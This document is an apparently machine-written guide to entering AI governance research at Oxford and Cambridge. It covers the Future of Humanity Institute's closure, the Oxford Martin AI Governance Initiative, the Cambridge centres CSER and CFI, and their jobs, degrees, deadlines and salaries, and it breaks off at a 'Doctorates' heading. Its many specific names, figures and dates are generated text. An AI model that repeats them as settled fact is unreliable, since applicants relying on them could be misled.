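# Oxford and Cambridge University Centres as Routes into AI Governance Research in the UK

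## How university centres work and why the Future of Humanity Institute closed

AI governance is the study and design of the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. In the UK, anyone who wants to research it at a university will probably look first at Oxford and Cambridge. Oxford has the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a research group in the Oxford Martin School. Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), both within its Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH). Until April 2024 Oxford also had the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an older group that studied humanity's long-term prospects and built one of the early academic teams on AI governance. The university closed it after 19 years. By then, AI companies and governments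 had taken up many of its subjects.

The surviving centres have arrangements similar to FHI's, so applicants should know how these work and how they can fail.

### What a research centre is

A university research centre is a named group of researchers who work on a shared subject under a director, inside a larger body such as a faculty, school or institute. Its money comes largely from outside grants. A foundation, research council, company or rich individual promises money for a particular purpose over a set number of years, and the director uses it to hire people. When the grant ends, the jobs usually end too, unless the director has found another grant.

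The university normally employs a centre's staff, and its rules on pay, recruitment and travel apply to everyone in the group. Grants also go through the university. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, recommended £2,395,000 for the running costs of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, the funds went through a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation, and the university. So a director with a willing donor and a good candidate may still need a third party to accept the grant, approve the post and issue the contract.

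A generous donor also can't do much about salaries, because the university's pay rules set them. Tom Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter on FHI, describes a Yale law graduate who came to the institute as an unpaid intern and changed the paper in the coffee machine. He later became a junior administrator there, on very low pay because of those rules.

### Ways of belonging to one

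People can join a centre in several ways, only some of which are jobs. Most of the jobs are fixed-term, meaning employment ends on a set date unless the university renews the contract.

| Role | Paid job? | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student (PhD; Oxford's name for it is DPhil) | No. Students owe fees and live on a scholarship if they win one | Three or four years; a university department has to admit the student |
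| Research assistant | Yes | Fixed-term; works on someone else's project, often without a doctorate |
| Postdoc | Yes | Fixed-term research job for someone who has a doctorate |
| Assistant professor | Yes | Research with teaching or supervision; permanent or fixed-term, depending on the post |
| Affiliate | No | A title and a place in the centre's seminars; the person earns a living elsewhere |
| Visiting fellow | Sometimes | A short stay, on a stipend, a home employer's salary or savings |

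Job titles are a poor guide to which of these is on offer. Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute's final report, describes the professor and blogger Robin Hanson as an FHI "research associate", meaning an outside collaborator. At Cambridge, a research associate is normally a salaried postdoc. Applicants can learn more from whether the advert gives a salary and an end date.

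### The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project. Its first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur whose donations also created what is now the Oxford Martin School. The Faculty of Philosophy became the institute's administrative home.

For years FHI was small and short of cash, with three salaried researchers besides the director. According to Sandberg, the Martin School supplied 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016, the reinsurance company Amlin 20% and private donors another 20%. Staff sometimes took on research that held little interest for them because it brought in money. Sandberg himself managed to stay through a series of grant-funded posts. The Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's page *Anders Sandberg* lists a post on ENHANCE, an EU project on human enhancement, then a James Martin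 fellowship, then from 2013 a role in the Amlin collaboration on the risks of risk modelling.

Money stopped being the main constraint after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of AI that surpasses human ability, became a bestseller. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018, and the donation behind the second grant was the largest the faculty had ever received. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined to set up a Governance of AI Program, which grew into FHI's biggest team. From 2018, people could also join FHI through scholarships for Oxford doctoral students, whose fields ranged from law to zoology, or through a Research Scholars Programme that gave promising young researchers two years at the institute. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, plus a changing set of interns, summer fellows and visitors.

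A large part of the £13.3m was never spent. Sandberg says this was because the faculty had little administrative capacity to process hires and then stopped them. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement dates the freeze on hiring and fundraising to 2020. Ough's article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (*Asterisk* magazine, November 2024) dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and adds that it was occasionally relaxed through negotiation. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

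FHI could also struggle to accept new funding. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher who had led a Covid-19 forecasting project, wanted to extend it worldwide and had an offer of philanthropic funding. As Ough tells it, the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit meant to spend it on outside software engineers, and the extension never happened. FHI's administrators had a joke unit for bureaucratic work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

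The governance team left in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). According to Sandberg's report, the team left to escape restrictions that the faculty administration had imposed. GovAI gave a more specific trigger in its announcement that year: Dafoe had the chance of a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI company, and Oxford would not let him hold both posts. Both accounts can be true. When it relaunched, GovAI thanked Oxford for "an excellent initial home" and said that the greater flexibility of a nonprofit would let it do more to bring new people into the field.

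FHI's remaining senior staff discussed handing management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university. None of these things happened, and Ough notes that staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, heard the news in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

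### Why it closed

Oxford has never given a public reason for closing FHI. Its statement to Ough said only that the university regularly considers the best structures for research and that "after such consideration" it had decided to close the institute. A second statement, obtained by the blog Daily Nous and reproduced in the LessWrong forum thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, called the decision difficult but gave no reason for it. According to Bostrom, the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

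FHI's own explanation for its closure is what Sandberg's report calls "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", in which an institute used to moving fast met rigid rules and slow decisions. The faculty's control over appointments did the most harm. It was nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines other than philosophy or candidates without a conventional academic background. But in a section on failures, Sandberg concedes that "we did not invest enough in university politics" to keep a stable relationship with the faculty, and admits several serious missteps in communication with other parts of the university.

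Other former staff put more of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a senior member of staff who later became CSER's founding executive director, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough, who quotes him, collected examples, most of them petty. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, which the faculty kept paying for. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the Research Scholars Programme, raised a more serious problem when he resigned in August 2021. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who had put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with Oxford. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant. It reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom said this set FHI back by about a year.

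In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him and investigated, and in August 2023 told him that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says Oxford also told him that the email played no part in the closure, and Ough found that the university had not contradicted him. The scandal cannot have caused the freeze, which began in 2020, though it may have affected FHI's standing. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday* recalled advising a review of FHI's place in Oxford before the scandal, when relations were already "highly dysfunctional".

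The bureaucratic and managerial explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes acknowledge. Both describe a small faculty responsible for an institute that had outgrown it, and they disagree mainly over who should have given way. However, almost all the evidence comes from people who worked at FHI. The man who chaired the faculty from 2018 declined to talk to Ough, and nobody outside the university knows how the faculty weighed the matter.

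It is unclear whether FHI would have survived if it had behaved better. In 2024 Ough cited the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a more conventional group that worked on how to do the most good, as proof that such a centre could coexist with the same faculty. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025, and the closing notice on its website does not explain why. Oxford remained interested in AI. Ough records that within four months of closing FHI, the university announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, with entirely new staff.

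### Short contracts and the 30% figure

FHI deliberately hired on renewable contracts of two or three years. Sandberg writes that dismissing someone at Oxford is practically impossible, so a short contract was the only way to take a chance on an unusual candidate and let them go if it went badly. He estimates that FHI offered an extension to "maybe about 30%" of its hires when their first contract ended.

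Short contracts made the hiring freeze much more damaging. If 40 people hold contracts of two or three years, between 13 and 20 of them expire every year, and a centre that cannot hire loses that many people unless it can extend their contracts. Sandberg wrote in a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), that the short contracts were "not great career-wise" for the people on them and "really bit us once we could not hire".

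The estimate is a reason for applicants to plan a first contract at a centre like FHI as if it will be their only one. Most people there did not get a second, so it made sense to arrive knowing what they wanted to publish and whom they wanted to meet by the end of year two.

The figure supports little beyond that, because it is one insider's recollection, without a count behind it. Sandberg does not say whether it includes the Research Scholars, whose places lasted two years by design, or people whose contracts ran out during the freeze, when the quality of their work may have had little to do with the outcome. He also does not say how many wanted to stay. Leaving FHI was often no setback, and Sandberg says that the junior researchers it lost have "gone on to great things". Most importantly, the figure reflects a policy of hiring speculatively and keeping a few. Another centre might lose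 just as many people because its grants expire, or keep most of them because a funder renews, so it is better to ask for that centre's own record.

### Questions to ask of any centre

An applicant can put these to the contact named in an advert, or better, to someone who has recently left.

- Which body houses the centre, and how do the two get on? FHI had come to employ more non-philosophers than philosophers, but a philosophy faculty still controlled its appointments. Ask whether the centre has moved recently or expects to, and whether the university is reviewing it.
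- Who pays? A centre with a single large funder depends on that funder's priorities, while one with many small grants may expect its staff to work on whatever the grants specify. Find out which grant would pay for the post in question and what it obliges the holder to produce.
- Until when? Compare the last day of the contract with the last day of the grant behind it. If they coincide, an extension depends on money that nobody has raised yet.
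- Who may approve a hire or an extension? The director may want to keep someone and have no power to do it. FHI's unspent millions are the reason to ask this even of a rich centre. Ask how long the last appointment took from advert to first day, and whether any freeze is in force.

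## Getting into AI governance research at Oxford

AIGI is now the main base for AI governance research at Oxford. It is part of the Oxford Martin School, where people from different departments work together on shared problems, so it doesn't depend on a single-subject faculty as FHI did. Departments still matter, though, and at least one job that AIGI funded in 2026 was in the Department of Engineering Science.

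AIGI's co-directors are Robert Trager, an international relations scholar who also has a post at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, and Maike Osborne, who works on machine learning. Some AIGI pages still give Osborne's first name as Michael.

AIGI's largest body of published work is on relations between states. Its *International AI Governance* page lists the themes as sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and preventing war. Its Technical AI Governance programme (TAIG) develops tools such as ways to audit an AI system without exposing private data. Marta Ziosi leads a group on risk management and technical standards. According to the *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025), a group on social impacts has added a strand on finance, and the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo has begun work on how to build institutions for governing AI.

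AIGI staff also organise a lot of meetings. In 2025 they ran or co-hosted events in New Delhi, Geneva, Shanghai and Vancouver, and several in Oxford. Someone who wants only to write papers may find AIGI a poor fit.

### How states could check an AI agreement

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines whether countries could tell if others were keeping to an agreement on AI. Ben Harack, who led the report, is a doctoral student with a background in international relations, semiconductor physics and software engineering.

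Suppose two rival states agree not to use their civilian data centres for military AI. Each wants proof that the other is complying, but neither will let foreign inspectors read its data. The report proposes a way round this:

1. The state under inspection runs its computations in its own data centre. Hardware there produces a "cryptographic commitment", a short string that fixes what the data and code were without revealing them.
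2. Later, the state submits the real data and code to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and monitor together. The commitments show whether these are the originals.
3. The other state's tests run inside the neutral centre, and only the results come out.

The tests can also stay secret. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a state that had seen the questions could prepare a model to pass them.

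The hard part is producing commitments that a rival would trust. One option is confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that lets code run on private data and reveals only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have already demonstrated this kind of exchange. But in *AI Verification* (2026), an article for the website Lawfare, Harack warns against assuming that current versions could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The other option is to put new monitoring hardware in the data centre's network. The underlying technology is mature, but nobody knows how much installing it at scale would cost or how long it would take.

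Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could spread the training of a large model across many small data centres and that treaties might have to cover secret military uses. They still concluded that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources. They thought states could not yet verify compliance with rules for what happens in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, the prospects for verifying agreements on AI-enabled weapons would remain limited.

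The conclusion about data centres depends on unfinished engineering and on governments wanting that work done. AIGI's latest vacancies are for people to work on the engineering.

### How company safety rules compare with other industries'

Ziosi's work requires less hardware and more patient reading of documents. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. A safety framework is a company's own policy for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. The standards are older and more general, although some cover particular fields such as medical devices.

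The team compared the two sets of documents at each of the usual stages of risk management, looking for what one had and the other lacked. The stages were setting criteria, identifying risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable and reducing them.

Safety standards and AI companies' frameworks differ most clearly in how they define unacceptable risk. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. AI companies mostly describe a capability in words, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, and promise safeguards once a model has it. Standards define risk by how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. The companies rarely explain in their frameworks how a test score translates into either, so it's hard to know whether "high" risk in one area is comparable to "high" risk in another.

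The standards also have gaps. They are abstract, they weren't written with today's general-purpose models in mind, and the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards only every five years. Some companies run a quick test for warning signs and investigate further if they find any, but general risk standards rarely mention this practice. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards combine the rigour of the existing ones with new company practices like this. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited, because a company may do things internally that its public framework leaves out.

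A follow-up, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), lists unsolved problems and who is best placed to work on them, without proposing solutions. Applicants looking for a project could start there.

The verification report had 27 authors and the comparison had 23, many of whom worked outside Oxford. So people can contribute to AIGI's research before they work or study there.

### Postdoctoral jobs

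AIGI was hiring steadily in 2026. In the spring, the university advertised postdocs in AI and risk, AI and law, and AI and geopolitics. In September, it sought a senior researcher in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and AI safety for TAIG. Two posts in AI verification then appeared on the Oxford Martin School's *Vacancies* page. All six have closed, but they show what AIGI tends to offer.

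| Post | Closed in 2026 | Background | Salary | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and risk | 8 April | Strong record of independent scholarship and policy engagement "highly desirable" | Grade 8: £49,119 to £58,265; Grade 7 possible for a less experienced candidate | Two years |
| AI and law | 18 May | Criteria in the job description | Grade 7: £39,424 to £47,779 | One year |
| AI and geopolitics | 5 June | Criteria in the job description | Grade 7: £39,424 to £47,779 | Two years |
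| Interpretability and AI safety (senior) | 22 September | PhD in machine learning, computer science or a related field; strong publications | £49,119 to £58,265 | One year, with a possible second |
| AI verification | 9 November | Doctoral-level or equivalent expertise in a technical area of AI | Grade 7: £40,178 to £48,700 | Two years |
| AI verification (senior) | 9 November | Advanced technical expertise in AI; able to research independently | Grade 8: £50,067 to £59,396 | Two years |

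The subjects are broader than the job titles suggest. The lawyer could work on AI regulation, on adapting existing law or on AI's effect on the rule of law. The geopolitics post covered great-power competition, national security and the role of global institutions. All three spring posts combined academic research with work for policymakers. The verification salaries are about 2% higher than those for the same grades in the spring, probably because the pay scale changed.

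The two verification posts belonged to the same grant-funded project on how to check that AI data centres are following agreed rules. Both postholders would write academic papers and policy reports and supervise research assistants. The junior researcher would contribute to the project's agenda and collaborate with others on it, while the senior researcher would pursue an independent agenda, help set the project's direction and build relationships with governments, companies and other outside groups. The senior salary starts £9,889 above the junior starting salary and is higher than the top of the junior scale.

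A good thesis might therefore be enough for the junior post, while a candidate for the senior one would need to show research they had started themselves and existing contacts outside academia. The junior advert listed policy or practical experience, for example in arms control, only as something the ideal candidate would have.

A governance background isn't always necessary. The two postdocs who joined AIGI in autumn 2025, Rivka Mitchell and Isaac Friend, had both just come from technical doctorates at Oxford, Mitchell's on random graphs and Friend's on quantum networks.

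Candidates for the spring posts sent a CV and a statement explaining how they met each essential and desirable criterion in the job description, so a general covering letter would have been a mistake. The adverts for the spring posts and the September one stayed open for 20 to 35 days, and the spring interviews came about three weeks after the deadline. It's worth preparing a CV and some examples of policy work before a suitable post appears.

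### Doctoral study through TAIG

TAIG, which AIGI runs with the Department of Engineering Science, funds doctoral students to do technical research that is useful for policy. According to AIGI's *Why TAIG?* page, each student gets full funding, money for computing, a technical supervisor and a second supervisor in governance, policy or law. Possible research topics include the oversight of computing infrastructure, tests of what models can do, and information security.

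Seven students started TAIG in autumn 2025. Students need a technical background, so it is a poor route for most lawyers and political scientists. They can instead take a doctorate in their own department and affiliate with AIGI. Luise Eder, for example, is a doctoral student at Oxford's Centre for Socio-Legal Studies and an AIGI affiliate.

Applying to TAIG takes several steps, and the last is easy to miss.

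1. Choose a route. AIGI's *Studentship Structure* page describes two. On the direct route, the applicant proposes a project to Computer Science or Engineering Science and can start research at once, with optional courses. The other route goes through the Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS) centre for doctoral training, where students spend the first year mainly on courses and AIGI then matches them to a governance project.
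2. Read what the programme wants. AIGI's *How to Apply?* page recommends two papers before drafting a proposal, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* and *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. It also encourages applicants to contact possible supervisors.
3. Apply to the department or to AIMS through the university's normal admissions system, and make sure that referees submit on time. TAIG can't admit anyone itself.
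4. Email TAIG's programme manager to say that the application is in. Without this separate message, the TAIG panel may never review it. The contact in the last cycle was Sami Wymes.

AIMS is the more structured option. According to Oxford's course page, students take 16 courses in the first year, with morning lectures and afternoon lab work, followed by two projects of ten to twelve weeks each. Full-time students later spend a month or two in an industrial lab. The course lasts four years, compared with three to four for a direct DPhil. It probably suits a good mathematician or physicist who hasn't yet done much machine learning, but someone with a project ready may find the first year slow.

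| Route | Deadlines for 2026 entry | Deadlines for 2027 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Direct DPhil | 2 December 2025 for departmental funding; 3 March 2026 if TAIG had studentships left | 2 December 2026, now past |
| AIMS | 28 January 2026 | 27 January 2027, at midday |

Applicants who miss the December deadline may still be able to use the direct route for 2027. The course pages for Engineering Science and Computer Science provide for a later final deadline, and either course may stay open after that if it has places. It is less clear whether TAIG will have money for late applicants. In June 2026 AIGI stated on its TAIG page only that the 2026 cycle had closed, and a November list of funded studentships in Engineering Science did not include a TAIG award. Applicants should ask the programme manager about funding before they write a proposal.

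The AIMS *Industry studentships* page lists a fully funded four-year place with AIGI from October 2027, under Osborne and Trager, on technical AI governance and safety. Applicants normally need a first or a strong upper second in a subject such as computer science, engineering, physics or mathematics, but not a master's degree. They should quote the reference AIMS-AIGI-2027 on the application form and email Wendy Adams at AIMS after applying. It would also be sensible to write to TAIG's programme manager.

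The award covers fees and a stipend, but the advert doesn't give the amount. For 2026 entry, the AIMS *Study Here* page listed £31,000 for students who qualified for home fees, under a pilot scheme that may not apply to this award.

### What happens when the grant ends

TAIG began with a grant of £4,251,555 over four years, or a little over £1m a year, for postgraduate students, postdocs and visiting faculty. Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the award on its website under *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025), dated March 2025.

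If the four years run from the award date, they end in March 2029. Most of the doctorates that began in 2025 will be finished or nearly finished by then, but a student who starts a four-year course in October 2027 will have more than two and a half years left.

This may not be a problem. The grant could have started later than the award date, and universities can set aside the full cost of a studentship at the start. The AIMS advert's promise of four funded years also suggests that somebody has planned beyond 2029. But the published grant record doesn't show whether the third and fourth years are covered. An applicant with an offer should get a written answer on who pays for those years and whether the university guarantees the money if the grant isn't renewed.

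### Fellowships and affiliation

Established social scientists can get involved without moving to Oxford. In 2026 AIGI started an AI Academic Upskilling Program for 15 to 20 scholars in political science and related fields, who did not need to know anything about AI. AIGI's *Call for Applications* (2026) describes monthly online training, small groups to develop research proposals, and a conference in Oxford from 8 to 10 October, with travel and accommodation paid. Fellows could then compete for seed grants and for "course buyouts", which pay a university to release someone from teaching.

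AIGI's call was open from 27 April to 10 May, so anyone interested in a second round may want to ask early whether there will be one. The contact was Julia Morse, a visiting fellow. Fellows could use the programme to start a line of research, but they needed income from elsewhere.

Going by their titles, 42 of the 61 people listed on AIGI's website in April 2026 were affiliates, 10 were staff and 9 were visiting fellows or advisers. The last group included Allan Dafoe, who had set up FHI's governance programme. Among the affiliates were 14 doctoral students and 3 faculty members. The other 25 affiliates were mostly research affiliates, many of whom had jobs at think tanks, companies or nonprofits.

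The long list can make AIGI look like a much bigger employer than it is, but affiliation can still lead to substantial work. Matthew Sharp, who works at the consultancy Access Partnership, led an AIGI paper on unequal access to AI agents, and Andrew Sutton, a former banker, leads the finance strand. Both arrived with expertise that the staff lacked. A specific offer to help with a paper is therefore more likely to succeed than a request for an affiliation.

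### Other places at Oxford

- The Institute for Ethics in AI suits academics who have a salary or sabbatical pay and want a term in Oxford. Opportunities for Youth (2025), a listings site, described its visiting fellowships for 2026–27 as offering up to nine weeks' free accommodation, economy airfare, a networking allowance and a desk. Applications closed on 5 January 2026. If the next round follows the same calendar, it will close in early January 2027.
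- The Oxford Internet Institute is a social science department that studies digital technology and teaches master's and doctoral students. It suits people who want a degree and are interested in platforms, data and online life as well as advanced AI.
- The Blavatnik School of Government teaches public policy, including a one-year master's. It is a better choice for someone heading into government than for someone who wants to spend years on AI research. Trager's post there provides a link to AIGI.
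- Yarin Gal's machine-learning group in Computer Science suits technical graduates who want research experience, perhaps before a doctorate. In August 2026 it advertised for a research assistant in AI safety and security at £35,681 to £39,424, until 1 October 2027.
- The Oxford Witt Lab for Trust in AI, in Engineering Science, suits security researchers. Its postdoc in AI and security, which closed on 2 March 2026, paid £39,424 to £47,779 and ran to the end of 2027 on Open Philanthropy money.
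- TSG Lab takes doctoral students through the same departments as TAIG. Its *Vacancies* page also mentions occasional short-term work for research assistants and visits of 3 to 12 months, for which visitors usually find their own funding.
- The Institute for New Economic Thinking suits quantitative economists. A two-year postdoc there on forecasting technological change, including AI, closed on 27 November 2026 and paid £39,424 to £47,779.

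## Getting into AI governance research at Cambridge

Unlike AIGI, the Cambridge centres run their own degrees, so students can apply to them directly. Jobs are scarcer, with CSER and CFI advertising only a handful of AI research posts since 2024. CSER's other vacancies had little or nothing to do with AI.

### How the groups fit together

The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) houses three research centres. CSER studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, so its researchers work on AI as well as pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. CFI works only on AI, covering its nature, ethics and effects on society. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) aims to advance AI itself for people's benefit, and will mostly interest applicants with a technical or cognitive science background.

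A thesis on whether AI makes nuclear war more likely would fit CSER, while one on who is liable when an AI agent causes harm would fit CFI. A project on regulating the most powerful models could go to either. The two centres share a programme for this kind of work, AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), which studies the long-term effects of AI and how policy could change them.

AI:FAR still seems to be active. Its director is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, formerly of FHI, according to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile that was on the website of RUSI, a defence think tank, in April 2026. SCAI's *Seán Ó HÉIGEARTAIGH* (2025), a speaker page for a conference in Singapore, adds that he leads several AI governance projects with researchers in China. But there is no sign that AI:FAR is hiring, and its website showed no vacancies in November 2025. Anyone who wants to join would probably do better to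 write to Ó hÉigeartaigh with a specific proposal than to wait for an advert.

In May 2026 ITH's *People* page listed Sonja Amadae, a professor of international and global history, as CSER's director. Rachel Adams was CFI's executive director and Stephen Cave its academic director. ITH notes that Adams also founded and runs the Global Centre on AI Governance. Cave co-directs ITH with Anna Korhonen, who leads CHIA. No headline on ITH's home page up to late July announced a change in these posts.

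### Recent work on AI governance

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) is about what should happen next to the international AI summits that governments have held since the UK hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Haydn Belfield contributed as a CFI research fellow, along with people from AIGI, GovAI, Google DeepMind and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety. So a researcher at CFI can work closely with the Oxford groups. Belfield had already spent seven years at CSER, but was not on ITH's list of academic staff in May 2026.

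CSER has recently worked on AI and biology. An AI model that helps scientists with laboratory work might also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, though experts disagree about how much it would help. CSER ran a seminar series on the subject, and the write-up covers "hype, hazard and governance". In 2025 the centre advertised for a researcher to continue this work, partly by explaining why some advances had caused more concern than others.

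AI:FAR's older papers dealt more directly with rules for AI companies and governments. In one listed by CSER, Belfield and Christian Ruhl warn policymakers about claims of new arms races. In another, Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua discuss competition law. Competition law restricts agreements between rival companies, which could be a problem if AI developers need to cooperate on safety.

### Research jobs

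Two of seven CSER adverts between 2024 and August 2026 were specifically about AI. One was for the post on AI and biosecurity. The other was for a *Research Assistant (Part Time, Fixed Term)* to help Amadae for about 22 hours a week for 12 months from August 2025. The job's topics included nuclear war and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks.

The remaining five adverts were for a director, assistant professors in global risk (two adverts), a researcher in environmental risk and someone to work on Evidence Exchange, a scheme that connects civil servants with research. The assistant professors could have specialised in AI, and Alexandru Marcoci, one of the people who joined CSER in that role, specialises in it.

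The table compares four of the CSER posts with a CFI one. All have closed.

| Post | Centre | Closed | Salary | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor, social science of AI | CFI | 2 February 2025 | £46,485 to £58,596 | Permanent |
| Research associate, AI and biosecurity | CSER | 6 July 2025 | £37,174 to £45,413 | 12 months |
| Assistant professor, global risk and resilience | CSER | 8 February 2026 | £47,389 to £59,966 | Three years "in the first instance" |
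| Research assistant or associate, Evidence Exchange | CSER | 24 May 2026 | Assistant: £31,236 to £35,608; associate: £37,694 to £46,049 | Fixed-term |
| Research associate, environmental risk | CSER | 9 August 2026 | £37,694 to £46,049 | Until 30 September 2028 |

Cambridge usually calls its postdocs research associates. In 2026 their pay scale started £1,730 below the lower of the two Oxford postdoc grades advertised that spring.

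The biosecurity post lasted only a year because a single donation paid for it. According to the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2025), candidates needed an interest in policy and a PhD in a technical field, such as biology, computer science or modelling, so a political scientist would have struggled to qualify. A year is also a short time to answer a list of research questions, publish the results and find the next job.

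Social scientists and lawyers would have had a better chance with CSER's *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)* post in the AI:FAR team. Candidates could have a PhD in law, public policy, international relations or economics, among other subjects, or equivalent experience in government, industry or a nonprofit. The advert is still online, but the vacancy is not current. The advert has no date, but its job number is far lower than those of Cambridge adverts from 2024, so it probably dates from around 2022.

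The assistant professorships pay more and last longer, but they involve a lot of teaching. According to the University of Cambridge, the person appointed to the 2026 post would design and teach modules for CSER's master's degree, supervise and examine its students, and help with admissions and administration. Applicants needed a PhD, evidence of excellent teaching and the potential for internationally recognised research. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI* (2024) describes a CFI job with similar duties. CFI also welcomed applicants who could raise outside money for their own research.

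Candidates for the biosecurity post had to send a CV, a covering letter of up to 1,000 words, the names of two referees and a writing sample of up to 8,000 words. CFI also required a writing sample, and each candidate's three referees had to send their references before the closing date. The five adverts in the table stayed open for 37 to 55 days, longer than those at AIGI. That is enough time to ask for references, but probably not to write a good new article.

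### Master's degrees

Applicants can choose from three master's courses. An MPhil at Cambridge is a one-year master's degree, and an MSt is a part-time one whose students usually have jobs.

| | MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience | MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms | MSt in AI Ethics and Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | CSER | CFI | CFI |
| Length | 9 months full-time or 21 months part-time | 9 months full-time | Two years part-time |
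| Usual entry standard | Good 2:1 in any subject | First, or a case for an exception | 2:1, or relevant professional experience |
| Dissertation | Up to 12,000 words | Up to 12,000 words | 15,000 words |
| Deadline for 2027 entry | 8 December 2026 | 28 February 2027; 8 December 2026 for funding | 25 February 2027 |

The CSER course took its first students in October 2025, and the table gives the length and entry standard for that intake. According to the University of Cambridge, students get at least 48 hours of seminars, half on core modules about global risk and half on electives. They also spend eight hours learning futures methods, which are structured ways of thinking about what might happen. The electives change with the interests of the staff, so the amount of AI content varies from year to year. The course suits someone who wants to compare AI with other catastrophic risks, or who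 has not yet decided which risk to work on.

CFI's MPhil is the better choice for someone who is sure they want to study AI. Students take a core module and at least four electives, and can then build what CFI's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* page calls a stream. An example stream on AI safety and governance covers testing models, forecasting and international governance. Some classes simulate international negotiations. Students can write their essays on any topic within the course's scope, so a determined student could spend most of the year on governance.

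Joseph Fennell, a student on the course, wrote on the University of Cambridge's admissions site in April 2024 that there was "not much taught content on legal or regulatory frameworks". This has probably improved. CFI now lists the EU's AI Act and treaty design among the course's topics, and by May 2026 ITH listed Christoph Winter as an assistant professor of law and AI at CFI. Aspiring AI lawyers may still want to ask for the current module list.

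Neither MPhil includes much teaching. CFI's students get at least 36 hours of taught seminars over the year, and both courses provide about ten hours of individual supervision. The dissertation is worth half the final mark. People who already know what they want to write about will benefit most.

The MSt is for people who want to keep working while they study. Students come to Cambridge for four residential weeks and join online sessions in between. For the next intake, the residential weeks fall between September 2027 and September 2028. One of the four taught modules is on governing AI. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*, there are around 65 places and about four applicants for each. Overseas students can attend as visitors, without a student visa.

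MSt students can pay their fees in instalments. The £85 application fee and travel and accommodation for the residential weeks are extra. Fees for all three courses depend on whether a student counts as home or overseas, so applicants should check the exact figure with the university before they apply.

Someone who applies for CFI's MPhil in February can still get a place, but will have missed the university's main funding round in December. CFI's own course page gives December as the final deadline for everybody, which is another reason to apply by then. The December round includes the Gates Cambridge scholarships, which are for students from outside the UK. Applicants living in the United States had an earlier deadline, 14 October 2026. The last two rounds opened in early September and had funding deadlines in the first ten days of December, so people planning for 2028 can expect similar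 dates.

Both MPhils require a statement of interest, a research proposal of up to 500 words and two writing samples. For the CSER course, each sample must be 1,500 to 3,000 words, and the university does not accept one longer piece instead. CFI's samples are 2,500 to 5,000 words each, so people who apply to both courses may need two sets.

### Doctorates

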